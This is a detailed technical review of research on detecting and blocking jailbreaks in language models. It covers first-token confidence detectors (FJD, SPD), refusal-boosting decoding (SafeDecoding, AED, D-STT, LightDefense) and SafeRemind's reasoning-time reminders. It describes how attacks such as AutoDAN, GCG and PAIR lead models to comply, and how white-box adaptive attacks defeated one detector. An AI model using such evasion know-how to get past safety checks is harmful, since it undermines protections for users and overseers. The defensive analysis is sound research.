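| Guanaco 7B | 0.71 → 0.89 | 0.56 → 0.83 | 0.49 → 0.83 | 0.49 → 0.89 |
| Guanaco 13B | 0.77 → 0.75 | 0.63 → 0.84 | 0.47 → 0.82 | 0.53 → 0.84 |

The full method did well on Llama-2 and fairly well elsewhere, but the confidence results give much less support to the idea that jailbreaks leave a model unsure. Vicuna was usually more confident on AutoDAN jailbreaks than on harmless prompts, with an AUC of 0.17 for the 7B model and 0.05 for the 13B model. An AUC of 0.05 means that, in about 95 of 100 random pairs of a jailbreak and a harmless prompt, the 13B model was more confident on the jailbreak. This makes some sense because AutoDAN searches for prompts that make a compliant opening probable, and a successful search would tend to raise confidence.

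The added instruction reversed this, raising the AUCs to 0.80 and 0.94. Reversing the score would have given 0.83 and 0.95, so for AutoDAN on Vicuna the instruction added no information about which prompts were attacks. It did make low confidence a sign of an attack, as on Llama-2, which matters for a detector that always treats low confidence as suspicious. The handwritten attacks on Vicuna 13B are better evidence that the instruction helps. Confidence alone was close to guessing there, at 0.55 and 0.66, and reversing the score could not have raised it to 0.95.

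Chen and colleagues tested the two adjustments separately. For AutoDAN on Vicuna 7B, the AUC was 0.16 with neither, 0.17 with temperature scaling alone, 0.79 with the instruction alone and 0.80 with both. The exact wording of the instruction seems to matter little. On Llama-2 7B, four instructions gave AUCs of 0.92 to 0.96 for AutoDAN, and "Let's think step by step" did about as well as a sentence about safety. Gains of a few hundredths need some caution, though, because the paper reports both 0.89 and 0.92 for Llama-2 7B without any instruction.

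Sometimes the instruction made detection worse. The loss was small for AutoDAN on Guanaco 13B, as the table shows, but larger for AdvPrompter, a language model trained to write readable additions to harmful requests. On Vicuna 13B, confidence alone detected AdvPrompter's prompts with an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.72 for the full method.

One of the explanations that Chen and colleagues offer may account for the strong results on Llama-2. A safety-trained model may still assign some probability to a refusal even when a jailbreak succeeds, which lowers the probability of the compliant opening. If so, the effect should be strongest in the models that refuse most firmly. The experiments were not designed to test this, and the models differ in many other ways.

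The perplexity filter that Chen and colleagues included for comparison shows how badly a detector can fail when it assumes that attacks have higher perplexity than harmless prompts. On the encoded prompts, its AUC was below 0.03 for all six models. These prompts follow a fixed format and include examples, so they had lower perplexity under the reference model than ordinary requests. On optimised suffixes from GCG, the same filter scored between 0.96 and 0.99. Perplexity distinguished both kinds of attack almost perfectly, but in opposite directions, so no single threshold could have separated both from harmless prompts.

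### From an AUC to a working threshold

In use, a detector needs a single threshold, and the results Chen and colleagues report at chosen thresholds are less impressive. Against AutoDAN on Llama-2 7B, FJD caught 93% of attacks and flagged 13% of harmless prompts. On Vicuna 7B it caught 68% and flagged 23%, and on Guanaco 13B it caught 87% and flagged 44%.

Even these figures are probably too favourable, because the threshold apparently varied with the attack, and a real service doesn't know which attack is coming. On Vicuna 13B the false-positive rate was 3% in the test with PAIR (an attack in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request to another), 12% with AutoDAN and 31% with AdvPrompter. A single threshold applied to similar harmless prompts should give roughly the same rate each time.

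*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) later found the same kind of gap when it tested four other detectors that use hidden states, gradients or similar internal signals. The study used a curated set of instructions to set thresholds that should have flagged 5% of harmless prompts, then applied them to prompts from real users. On Llama-2, one detector flagged 23.6% of the harmless ones. For some attack families, the detector had a high AUC but caught few examples once the threshold was strict enough. The study did not test FJD, but FJD has the same weakness in principle, because its threshold also has to come from some sample of harmless prompts.

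### Cost, and attackers who know about the detector

FJD adds almost no running time. Llama-2 took 394 seconds to answer a set of harmless prompts without it and 396 seconds with it. With SmoothLLM, which generates ten answers per prompt, the model took 1,568 seconds.

The effect on ordinary answers is harder to judge. In one automated comparison of answer quality, the added instruction raised the model's win rate from 9.4% to 19.6%, and in another it lowered the score from 0.5 to 0.4. Chen and colleagues conclude that the instruction has little impact and sometimes helps. The doubled win rate is an improvement, but it suggests that the instruction changes answers more than "little impact" or "almost free" implies.

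FJD also worked well on attacks prepared against one model and then used on another. On Llama-3 8B, its AUC was between 0.88 and 0.94, depending on which model the attacks originally targeted. On GPT-3.5, where FJD used the probabilities that OpenAI's interface returned, its AUC was between 0.94 and 0.96.

FJD's main failure was in an adaptive test on Vicuna 7B, where attackers with full access to the model and the detector (a white-box setting) reduced its AUC to 0.48, which is no better than guessing. When they prepared their attacks on Llama-2 or Guanaco instead, FJD still detected them, with AUCs of 0.90 and 0.89 respectively. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping the detector secret, which could help a company that runs a closed model but not the users of an open model with a published defence.

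### A learned instruction

Chen and colleagues also built a version of FJD that learns its instruction from examples. The learned instruction is a list of numbers used in place of the words' internal representations, so it need not correspond to any readable sentence. Training changes only these numbers, leaving the model as it is, and pushes the first-token distribution towards certainty on harmless prompts and towards equal probabilities for all tokens on jailbreaks.

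The researchers trained the instruction on half of the GCG and AutoDAN prompts. On Vicuna 7B, this raised the AUC for AutoDAN from 0.80 to 0.997. Training helped much less with attacks that were not in the training set, raising the AUC from 0.86 to 0.93 for encoded prompts and from 0.80 to 0.86 for handwritten ones. Because the low confidence on jailbreaks is partly a result of this training, the trained version's success is weaker evidence of how jailbreaks affect a model without the trained instruction.

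### SPD: 250 numbers and a trained classifier

Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, started from a similar observation. They compared 1,000 harmless and jailbreak prompts and found that entropy at the first token of the answer was generally higher for the jailbreaks. One or two tokens usually held nearly all the probability after a harmless prompt, whereas more tokens were plausible after a jailbreak.

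Their explanation of this difference is less convincing than the measurement. Many attack programs search for a prompt that makes a chosen opening token more probable, and Candogan and colleagues argue that this lowers the logits of the other tokens. But that alone would concentrate the distribution on the chosen token and lower the entropy. They call the argument an intuition, not a full proof. SPD doesn't depend on it, because its classifier learns to recognise attacks from examples.

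For each of the first five positions of the answer, SPD takes the 50 highest probabilities and computes the negative logarithm of each:

$$h_{i,j} = -\log p_{i,j}$$

Here $i$ is the position and $j$ is the token's rank. A probability of 0.90 becomes 0.11, 0.05 becomes 3.0 and 0.001 becomes 6.9. The logarithm spreads out small probabilities that would otherwise all be close to zero. If the top token has a probability of 0.9999, for example, the other 49 tokens still give usable values. SPD thus avoids the overconfidence problem that FJD handles with temperature scaling.

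The 250 numbers include the logarithm of the first-token confidence and most of what determines the entropy. They do not identify the tokens the probabilities belong to, so the classifier can tell an answer that opens with an apology from one that opens with "Sure" only by the pattern of probabilities.

"Single pass" means that the model begins only one answer, whereas SmoothLLM needs ten. The model still has to write the first few tokens before the detector can decide. The decision took an average of 0.23 seconds per prompt on Llama-2, and the service can hold back the answer until it is made.

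The classifier is a support vector machine, a standard method for drawing a boundary between two groups of examples. It looks for the boundary that leaves the widest margin on both sides. The version in SPD measures how similar a new prompt's numbers $h$ are to those of each training example $h_m$, and adds up the results:

$$f(h) = \sum_m \alpha_m y_m e^{-\gamma \lVert h - h_m \rVert^2} + b$$

The label $y_m$ is $+1$ for an attack and $-1$ for a harmless prompt. Training sets the weights $\alpha_m$ and the constant $b$, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly an example's influence fades with distance from the new prompt. SPD flags the prompt if the total is positive. Because the boundary can curve, SPD can learn to treat high confidence, low confidence or both as suspicious, without anyone deciding in advance.

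### How well SPD worked

Candogan and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each model and tested it only on attacks that had succeeded against that model. They measured false positives on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, and QNLI, a set of short factual questions. The table gives both rates in that order.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Persuasion | All attacks | False positives |
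|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 99.8% | 100% | – | – | 99.8% | 0.3%, 0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 99.0% | 95.8% | 79.3% | 84.0% | 93.7% | 12.5%, 11.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.0% | 98.0% | – | – | 87.2% | 13.0%, 7.6% |
| GPT-4 | 60.0% | 100% | – | – | 85.0% | 10.0%, 9.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.3% | – | 71.0% | – | 91.2% | 16.5%, 10.8% |

The Llama-2 result is close to perfect, but 800 of its 1,100 test attacks were optimised suffixes, which don't disguise anything. PAIR prompts and persuasion prompts rarely worked on Llama-2, so Candogan and colleagues had too few successful ones to test. Persuasion prompts present a harmful request with arguments for answering it. The Vicuna results are a better measure of how SPD handles disguised requests. SPD caught 79% of the PAIR prompts and 84% of the persuasion prompts, of which there were only 25. It also flagged about 12% of harmless prompts.

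For OpenAI's models, Candogan and colleagues could obtain only the five highest probabilities at each position, so they used 25 positions instead of five to compensate. SPD then detected 34 of 40 attacks on GPT-4 (85%), with a false-positive rate of 9.5%. With so few attacks, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 93%. The restriction to five probabilities seems to reduce detection. When the researchers imposed it on Vicuna, the detection rate fell from 93.7% to 78.9%.

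SPD compared very well with earlier defences, but part of its advantage came from how the researchers scored the earlier defences. On Llama-2, SmoothLLM appeared to refuse up to 91% of harmless questions, because the scoring counted any answer with a phrase like "Sorry" as a refusal. When Llama Guard judged the answers instead, SmoothLLM's false positives on Llama-2 fell to zero, and one version detected almost as many attacks as SPD. SmoothLLM still needed about 20 model runs per prompt, and on Vicuna it missed most AutoDAN prompts under either scoring method.

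A comparison with RoBERTa was more informative. The researchers trained this small language model to classify the text of the prompts, using the same examples as for SPD on Vicuna. It caught 97% of GCG prompts but only 59% of PAIR prompts, and none of the AutoDAN or persuasion prompts. RoBERTa was at a disadvantage, because AutoDAN prompts are too long for it to process in full and it had only five persuasion prompts to learn from. However, SPD learned from the same five persuasion prompts and caught 21 of the 25 in the test. The probabilities evidently contain useful information that a small classifier doesn't easily get from the text.

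### What a trained classifier needs

The drawback of a classifier is that it needs examples of successful attacks, though a few can be enough. With one example of each attack type, SPD detected 96.6% of attacks on Llama-2 and flagged 0.3% of harmless prompts. SPD needed more examples on Vicuna, where one per type gave 76.3% detection and 23.1% false positives. Reaching the results in the table for Vicuna took 200 per type.

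The *kind* of example matters more. Candogan and colleagues trained classifiers for Vicuna on one type of attack at a time and tested them on the others:

| Tested on | Trained on GCG | Trained on AutoDAN | Trained on PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98% | 0% | 34% |
| AutoDAN | 0% | 99% | 13% |
| PAIR | 5% | 0% | 83% |
| Persuasion | 36% | 3% | 84% |

A classifier trained on AutoDAN prompts caught 99% of AutoDAN prompts but no GCG or PAIR prompts. Only the classifier trained on PAIR worked well on another type of attack, persuasion, which also uses a language model to rewrite the request. Candogan and colleagues conclude that a classifier needs examples from the same broad group as the attack. They consider this a minor drawback because retraining takes seconds. But somebody first has to notice the new kind of attack and collect successful examples, and until then the detector may miss nearly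 all attacks of that kind.

This result is also some evidence against the idea that disguised prompts share a common sign. If all jailbreaks left a model uncertain in the same way, a classifier trained on one type should catch at least some of the others. The evidence is not decisive, because in this kind of support vector machine the influence of each training example fades with distance. The classifier could therefore miss a shared pattern when new prompts lie far from its training examples. A simpler classifier, such as one with a straight boundary, would be a better test of whether a shared pattern exists.

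SPD can also flag harmless prompts that differ from its training examples. Candogan and colleagues tested it on programming tasks, which its training set did not contain. On Llama-2 it flagged 0.2% of them, and on Vicuna it flagged 67.6%. Adding 200 programming tasks to the training set reduced the Vicuna figure to 8.6%. So on Vicuna, the classifier had partly learned what its harmless training examples looked like and treated other prompts as attacks.

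FJD avoids some of these problems because it has only a temperature and a threshold to learn. Chen and colleagues found that a tenth of their training data gave nearly the same temperature as half. However, FJD always treats low confidence as suspicious, and without the added instruction this rule failed completely for AutoDAN attacks on Vicuna. SPD can learn a different rule for each model, which is safer when a signal changes direction, but only for the attacks and harmless prompts that its examples represent.

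The published figures don't show which detector is better. On PAIR prompts against Vicuna 13B, FJD caught 99% with a 3% false positive rate, while SPD caught 79% with a false positive rate of about 12%. But the two evaluations used different prompts, and FJD's threshold was probably chosen for that attack, whereas SPD used one classifier for four attacks.

Neither study used harmless prompts that matched the attacks in form. A harmless question in code, for example, might produce the same unusual first-token distribution as a harmful one, so it is unclear whether the detectors respond to harmful purpose or to unusual form.

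Candogan and colleagues also tried to attack Llama-2 without SPD detecting it, and never succeeded within the limits they set. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since they were testing their own defence and tried one approach on one model, the one on which SPD worked best.

### Later work

Both studies tested models that are now several generations old. Llama-2, Vicuna, Guanaco and GPT-4 date from 2023, and the newest model tested, GPT-4o-mini, is from 2024. Candogan and colleagues got good results on Llama-3, detecting 98% of GCG and 85% of PAIR prompts with about 2% false positives, but from only 70 attacks. None of these is a reasoning model. A reasoning model's first generated token usually opens its thinking, so it is not obvious which token position either detector should use.

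*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) describes a related detector that works before the answer begins. It tracks the entropy of the model's predictions as the model reads the prompt, and raises an alarm when entropy stays above its normal level for the service's own fixed instructions. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested it on optimised suffixes, many of them fluent, and chose harmless prompts that perplexity could not distinguish from the attacks. On Llama-2 7B, the detector's AUC was 0.88, compared with 0.46 for perplexity. But malicious requests without a suffix had much the same entropy as harmless ones, so the result is little evidence that the detector would catch disguised requests.

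*GUARD-SLM* (2026) trains the same kind of classifier as SPD, a support vector machine, on a small model's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, so the check can finish before the answer starts. Candogan and colleagues had already tried hidden states in place of probabilities. On Vicuna, false positives fell from about 12% to almost zero, and detection rose from 79% to 91% for PAIR prompts but dropped from 84% to 64% for the few persuasion prompts. Much of the information that separates attacks from harmless requests is apparently lost when the model turns its hidden state into 50 probabilities. Probabilities are easier to get, because some companies provide a few of them to customers, who have no access to hidden states.

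## LightDefense and other methods that raise the probability of a refusal

FJD and SPD flag suspicious prompts and leave the service to decide what to do with them. Other defences change the answer itself. Because safety training mostly affects an answer's opening tokens, these defences can make refusal-like openings more probable for a few steps and then return to normal decoding. But doing this to harmless requests causes over-refusal.

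### SafeDecoding and Alignment-Enhanced Decoding

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, started from an observation about Vicuna. Even when an optimised suffix made "Sure" by far the likeliest first token, "I", "Sorry" and "As" were still among the top candidates. To find and strengthen such tokens, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on its own refusals of 36 harmful requests. For the first two tokens of an answer, SafeDecoding considers only tokens that rank high in both models, and gives each one the score

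$$p(x) + \alpha\,(p'(x) - p(x))$$

where $p$ is the original model's probability and $p'$ is the fine-tuned copy's. Xu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 3, which makes the score $3p' - 2p$. A token gains if the copy favours it more than the original does. If the two models agree, as they should on harmless requests, the score is simply $p$.

On Vicuna 7B, PAIR's attack success rate fell from 88% to 4%, and each token took 7% longer to generate. However, in 31 of 250 answers the model refused and then complied.

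Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment-Enhanced Decoding* (AED), reasoned that competing objectives make both "Sure" and "Sorry" plausible, so the number of plausible tokens grows. Their Competitive Index measures this growth. It takes the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, counts them, and divides the count $S$ by the largest count seen on harmless prompts, $S_t$:

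$$I = \frac{S}{S_t}$$

Suppose the chosen total is 0.9 and harmless prompts never needed more than two tokens to reach it. A distribution of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 needs one token, so its index is 0.5. A distribution of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 needs all three, so its index is 1.5, which AED treats as a sign of danger.

As the index rises, AED gives more weight to a second set of logits, which the model computes from its partial answer without the user's prompt. The disguise can influence those logits only through what the model has already written. AED makes this adjustment for the first 30 tokens.

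The index worked much better on some models than on others. On AutoDAN prompts, 83% of the values for Vicuna were above 2, compared with 1% for Google's Gemma. AED raised the share of AutoDAN attacks that failed from 45.5% to 76.3% on Vicuna, but only from 22% to 34% on Gemma. Liu and colleagues reported that AED took 4% more time per token. In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran AED on Llama-2 and found that each token took almost seven times as long.

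### D-STT: forcing one token

Gu and colleagues' own method, D-STT, is simpler. They collected 72 refusals from a model and recorded the first token of each. D-STT draws the first token of every new answer from those tokens, whether or not the prompt is harmful, and the model then decodes the rest normally. The token is nearly always "I", which was the first token of 86% of Vicuna's refusals, 87.5% of Llama-2's, and all those they collected from Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.

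The method works because both refusals and helpful answers can begin with "I". After a harmful request, the next word is likely to be "cannot". When a user asked how to wrap a present, Llama-2 began its answer with "I'm glad you asked!"

Gu and colleagues argue that "I" activates a safety mechanism that the model learned in training. To test this, they forced the model to open with the neutral "Hi" instead. On Vicuna, PAIR succeeded 88% of the time without a defence, 46% with "Hi" and 6% with D-STT. So "I" has a special effect, but "Hi" achieved about half of the reduction, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from replacing whatever opening the attack had made likely. On Llama-2, "Hi" left the success rate at 18%, while D-STT cut it to zero.

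D-STT was less effective on newer models and on nested tasks. On Qwen2.5, PAIR succeeded 34% of the time, down from 78%. ReNeLLM, an attack that places the request inside another task, succeeded between 38% and 46% of the time on three of the four models. In one failure, Vicuna continued the forced "I" with a statement that it had finished the task, then supplied the harmful content.

The forced token also had side effects. Gemma 2 refused 20.8% of safe but sensitive-sounding prompts, up from 12%, although the increase on the other three models was two points or less. Qwen2.5's score on a programming test fell from 72% to 63%, even after a script had removed the extra opening sentence. Gu and colleagues call such losses "extremely marginal", which is fair for their mathematics test but not for the drop of almost nine points on the programming test. Longer forced openings reduced answer quality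 more. Llama-2's ratings fell by 23.5% with four forced tokens, compared with 1.5% with one.

### How LightDefense shifts the answer

*LightDefense* (Yang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shifts the first three tokens of the answer towards a refusal, by an amount that depends on the prompt. This is meant to avoid both fine-tuning a second model and treating every prompt alike.

To find out which tokens signal a refusal, they took 26 harmful requests, two from each of 13 categories, and had the model produce both a refusal and a harmful answer to each. They averaged the token distributions over the first few tokens of the refusals to get $P^+$, and did the same for the harmful answers to get $P^-$. The difference, $D(x) = P^+(x) - P^-(x)$, is what they call the safety-oriented direction. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

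| Token | $P^+$ (refusals) | $P^-$ (harmful answers) | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| "Sure" | 0.01 | 0.40 | −0.39 |

These numbers are the same for every prompt. The choice of examples matters somewhat. When all 26 requests came from a single category, the rate of harmful answers in one test rose from 4% to 10%.

At each of the first three steps, LightDefense combines the model's four most likely tokens with the four tokens that have the highest $D$ to form a set of candidates. Refusal tokens are therefore always available, no matter how improbable a jailbreak has made them. SafeDecoding, by contrast, keeps only tokens that both of its models rank high.

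### Two formulas that do not match

The paper then gives the new distribution over these candidates, in its equation 4, as

$$\text{softmax}\big(P(x) + \alpha D(x)\big)$$

where $P$ is the model's own distribution and $\alpha$ is the strength of the shift. Equation 5, which Yang and colleagues call equivalent, makes the new probability proportional to

$$P(x)\left(\frac{P^+(x)}{P^-(x)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

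The two are not equivalent. Softmax takes the exponential of its input, so equation 4 is proportional to $e^{P} \times e^{\alpha(P^+ - P^-)}$. To get equation 5, the input has to consist of logarithms:

$$\text{softmax}\big(\log P + \alpha(\log P^+ - \log P^-)\big) \propto P\left(\frac{P^+}{P^-}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The equations therefore match only if log-probabilities replace all the probabilities in equation 4. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021), an earlier method for steering models away from toxic language, uses the same pair of formulas with logits. The equivalence holds there because logits differ from log-probabilities only by a constant, which softmax cancels out.

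The mismatch is easiest to see when $\alpha$ is zero, because the defence should then do nothing. Equation 5 leaves probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 unchanged, but equation 4 changes them to 0.54, 0.23 and 0.23.

The two equations differ even more in how strongly they shift the probabilities. Suppose a jailbroken model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.90 and "Sorry" 0.05, with the values of $P^+$ and $P^-$ in the table above and $\alpha = 4$. Equation 4 makes "Sorry" about 6 times as probable as "Sure", while equation 5 makes it about 7 billion times as probable. If the software always picks the most probable token, it picks "Sorry" either way. If it samples between these two tokens according to their probabilities, it still picks "Sure" about one time in seven under equation 4. Yang and colleagues do not make clear which equation they used to get their results.

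### An uncertainty score based on rewording

LightDefense sets $\alpha$ using an uncertainty score from *SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), designed to catch answers that are confident but wrong. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3 gave the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question with a probability of 92%, but changed its answer for two of four rewordings of the question. Asking the same question repeatedly would probably not have exposed the problem, because a confident model tends to repeat its answer.

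LightDefense applies the same idea to the user's prompt. It creates $n$ slightly altered versions, generates an answer to each, and measures how similar they are to the answer to the original prompt, $Y_0$:

$$UQ = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(Y_0, Y_i)$$

The function $s$ measures the similarity of two texts and is 1 when they are the same. If the average similarity is 0.7, the uncertainty score is 0.3.

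This quantity compares whole answers, whereas entropy and first-token confidence come from a single token distribution. LightDefense has to compute it before normal decoding begins, because the strength of the shift must be known at the first token.

Yang and colleagues found that harmful prompts were associated with low uncertainty, the opposite of what AED assumes. The correlation between the uncertainty score and a prompt's harmfulness was −0.86, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. They suggest that harmful prompts often use specific, unambiguous language, which leaves the model less uncertain. Another possibility is that models refuse openly harmful requests in almost the same words each time, which would also lower the score.

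The measure of harmfulness is also a poor fit for disguised requests. It came from the Perspective API, which researchers commonly use to rate how toxic a text is. Google's Jigsaw unit helped to develop the API to improve online discussions, according to Jigsaw's *Research* page. A politely worded request for dangerous instructions may contain nothing toxic, and disguised requests are designed to look harmless, so the correlation is little evidence about them. The measurement will soon be impossible to repeat, because the service closes after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

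### Setting the strength of the shift

The strength of the shift is zero when the uncertainty score is above a threshold $\tau$. At the threshold or below it, the strength grows as uncertainty falls:

$$\alpha = \beta e^{\tau - UQ}$$

Yang and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.6 and the scale $\beta$ to 4, which gives these values:

| Uncertainty score | Strength of the shift |
|---|---|
| 0.76 | 0 |
| 0.61 | 0 |
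| 0.60 | 4.00 |
| 0.32 | 5.29 |
| 0 | 7.29 |

The strength jumps from 0 to 4 at the threshold and less than doubles over the rest of the range, so the rule works more like an on-off switch than a gradual adjustment. Its effect therefore depends heavily on where the threshold is.

Two of the values in the table come from a pair of prompts in the paper. A request for a guide to creating news scored 0.76, so LightDefense did not intervene and the model helped. A request for a guide to creating *fake* news, followed by an optimised suffix, scored 0.32, and the model refused. For this second prompt, the paper lists a strength of 5.51 instead of 5.29. Since 5.51 equals $4e^{0.32}$, the score itself may have been used as the exponent in place of $0.6 - 0.32$.

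Yang and colleagues present the pair as evidence that the score separates similar prompts with different levels of harm. But only the harmful prompt has an unreadable suffix, so either the suffix or the harmful goal could have lowered the score. A fairer comparison would add an equally unreadable suffix to the harmless prompt or remove the suffix from the harmful one.

Adjusting the strength reduced over-refusal. Vicuna answered 62.2% of safe prompts with a fixed strength and 96.2% when the rule adjusted it. The rate of harmful answers was 2% with the fixed strength and 4% with the rule.

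### Results on Vicuna and Llama-2

Yang and colleagues tested LightDefense on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and Llama-2. Besides GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, they used DeepInception, which nests a request inside layers of fiction, and SAP30, a set of attack prompts that people and a language model wrote together. They also used XSTest, which contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. The last row of the table gives the share of safe prompts that the model answered, where higher is better. The other rows give attack success rates.

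| Test | Vicuna, no defence | Vicuna, SafeDecoding | Vicuna, LightDefense | Llama-2, no defence | Llama-2, SafeDecoding | Llama-2, LightDefense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% | 4% | 0% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 88% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 88% | 4% | 0% | 18% | 4% | 0% |
| DeepInception | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| SAP30 | 83% | 9% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 92% | 5% | 4% | 12% | 1% | 0% |
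| XSTest, safe prompts answered | 97.8% | 92.2% | 96.2% | 98.7% | 94.5% | 97.5% |

The drop from no defence to LightDefense on Vicuna is far too large to be due to chance. LightDefense's advantage over SafeDecoding is small on the attacks and clearer on safe prompts, where it caused fewer refusals.

However, Yang and colleagues evidently reused earlier results in their comparison with SafeDecoding. For the five attacks, their figures for the undefended models and for SafeDecoding exactly match those that Xu and colleagues had published. A separate harm score also matches, even though Xu and colleagues obtained theirs from GPT-4 and Yang and colleagues describe using a different scoring model. Differences of a few points could therefore come from how the two groups ran their tests.

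The way these studies count successful attacks is a more serious problem. They mainly search the answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and treat an answer that contains one as safe. This favours defences that promote refusal-like openings, because an answer that refuses and then complies counts as a success for the defence. The phrase search can also badly undercount successful attacks when there is no defence. When Gu and colleagues tested AutoDAN on undefended Qwen2.5, the search gave an attack success rate of 18%, but GPT-4 rated the same answers at an average of 4.34 on a harm scale from 1 to 5. Even if every answer in that 18% scored 5, the answers counted as safe must have averaged about 4.2.

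For D-STT, two people checked 50 apparently safe answers from each model and found no harmful continuations. Yang and colleagues report no such check for LightDefense. They acknowledge that a protected model sometimes refuses and then complies, but they do not say how often. They propose monitoring later tokens to catch this.

The XSTest results are also uncertain. Yang and colleagues examined how their settings, including the threshold, performed on XSTest and then evaluated the method on the same prompts, which tends to make results look better than they would on new ones. Their figures for undefended models are also hard to reconcile with those of Gu and colleagues. In LightDefense's tests, undefended Llama-2 refused 1.3% of the safe prompts and Vicuna 2.2%, while Gu and colleagues measured 41.2% and 34.0%. Gu and colleagues gave Llama-2 a long safety instruction, which may explain part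 of the gap for that model, but their instruction for Vicuna only asked for helpful, detailed and polite answers. If the true rates are closer to those Gu and colleagues measured, LightDefense's safe-prompt results provide little evidence about over-refusal in ordinary use.

### The cost of several answers per prompt

Yang and colleagues describe LightDefense as lightweight and report that it takes 1.01 times as long per generated token as normal decoding. This per-token figure does not show how much time is added by generating the extra answers that the uncertainty score requires.

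Gao and colleagues found that their score stopped improving at about five rewordings. With five rewordings, LightDefense would generate six answers, one to the original prompt and one to each rewording, before it began the answer that the user sees. Yang and colleagues do not clearly state how many rewordings they used. They set $k$ to 4, but use $k$ for both the number of candidate tokens and the number of rewordings.

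Gao and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation and point out that a service can generate the answers in parallel. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation, and the user still waits for the slowest of these answers before the visible one starts. A service could save computation by comparing only the beginnings of the answers, but that would produce a different score, which would need its own threshold.

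The claim that LightDefense needs no auxiliary model also depends on how it alters the prompt. Gao and colleagues used ChatGPT to paraphrase prompts. Adding meaningless tokens or changing the system's instructions doesn't require another model, but in their tests paraphrasing gave the best-calibrated scores in more than half of cases.

Results on older models such as Vicuna and Llama-2 do not reliably carry over to newer ones. When Gu and colleagues tested SafeDecoding on Qwen2.5, a 2024 model, PAIR still succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 4% on Vicuna. On Gemma 2, SafeDecoding often made the model end its answer immediately. LightDefense relies on a similar shift in the opening tokens, but Yang and colleagues did not test it on newer models.

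## SafeRemind, which adds safety reminders while a model reasons

LightDefense and similar methods change the opening of the visible answer. Before that answer, a reasoning model writes a long intermediate text, in which it typically restates the request, tries approaches and checks its work. A special token marks the end of this thinking, and the model writes its answer with the thinking still in its context. A defence can therefore change the answer by adding text to the thinking, without changing the prompt or forcing the answer's first words.

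### How reasoning can expose a disguise or accept it

A model's reasoning can reveal that a request is disguised, because the model has to work out what the request means. For example, if a harmful request is split into fragments, its purpose may first become explicit in the reasoning. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) describes a benchmark of such cases, in which no fragment states the whole harmful request but the fragments together imply it.

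However, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed in *ReasoningGuard* that models can identify malicious intent while restating a request and still write harmful steps later. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that after harmless training on subjects such as mathematics or code, models reasoned their way into helping with harmful requests. Including as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning in the training gave one model a refusal rate above 95%.

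Researchers have located the failure at different points. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), a classifier trained on hidden states found that the tendency to refuse stayed strong throughout the thinking, then dropped sharply just before the answer. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared three reasoning models with related models that do not reason, and found a drop at the first token of the thinking. The two studies used different measurements, so both drops may be real, but they suggest different moments for a defence to intervene.

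### The procedure

Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, proposed SafeRemind, which uses entropy to choose the moment. It works as follows:

1. The model writes its thinking normally until it produces a line break.
2. The software calculates the entropy of the next token distribution, which covers the possible first tokens of the next paragraph.
3. If the entropy is below 0.5 and the thinking does not yet contain a reminder, the software appends one.
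4. The model continues from the longer text. The software deletes nothing, so any harmful reasoning before the reminder stays in the context.

SafeRemind thus intervenes at *low* entropy, when one or a few next tokens are much more probable than the rest. Kim and colleagues do not give the base of the logarithm, but software usually uses the natural logarithm, which gives smaller values than bits. On that scale, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.39 and would trigger a reminder, while probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 have an entropy of 1.09 and would not. Raising the threshold makes reminders more frequent because less confident predictions can also trigger them.

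The reminder is a fixed three-sentence text, written in the first person to resemble the model's own reasoning. It contains a question about whether the request might be harmful, a list of 14 kinds of content the model must not provide, and a warning that adding a disclaimer may not be enough. Kim and colleagues added the warning because models sometimes recognised harm and then gave a harmful answer with a disclaimer.

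The text is therefore closer to a conditional instruction to refuse than to a neutral prompt to reconsider. The 14 kinds of content it lists also closely match the categories of Llama Guard 3, which scored the answers, so the defended model was given roughly the criteria used to score it.

### Why it acts when entropy is low

Kim and colleagues chose to intervene when a model is not hesitating, based on a small experiment with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. They gave it 100 harmful requests, kept the 87 usable responses, and had GPT-4.1 label each paragraph of the thinking as questioning the request's safety, refusing, pursuing the harmful request, or neutral.

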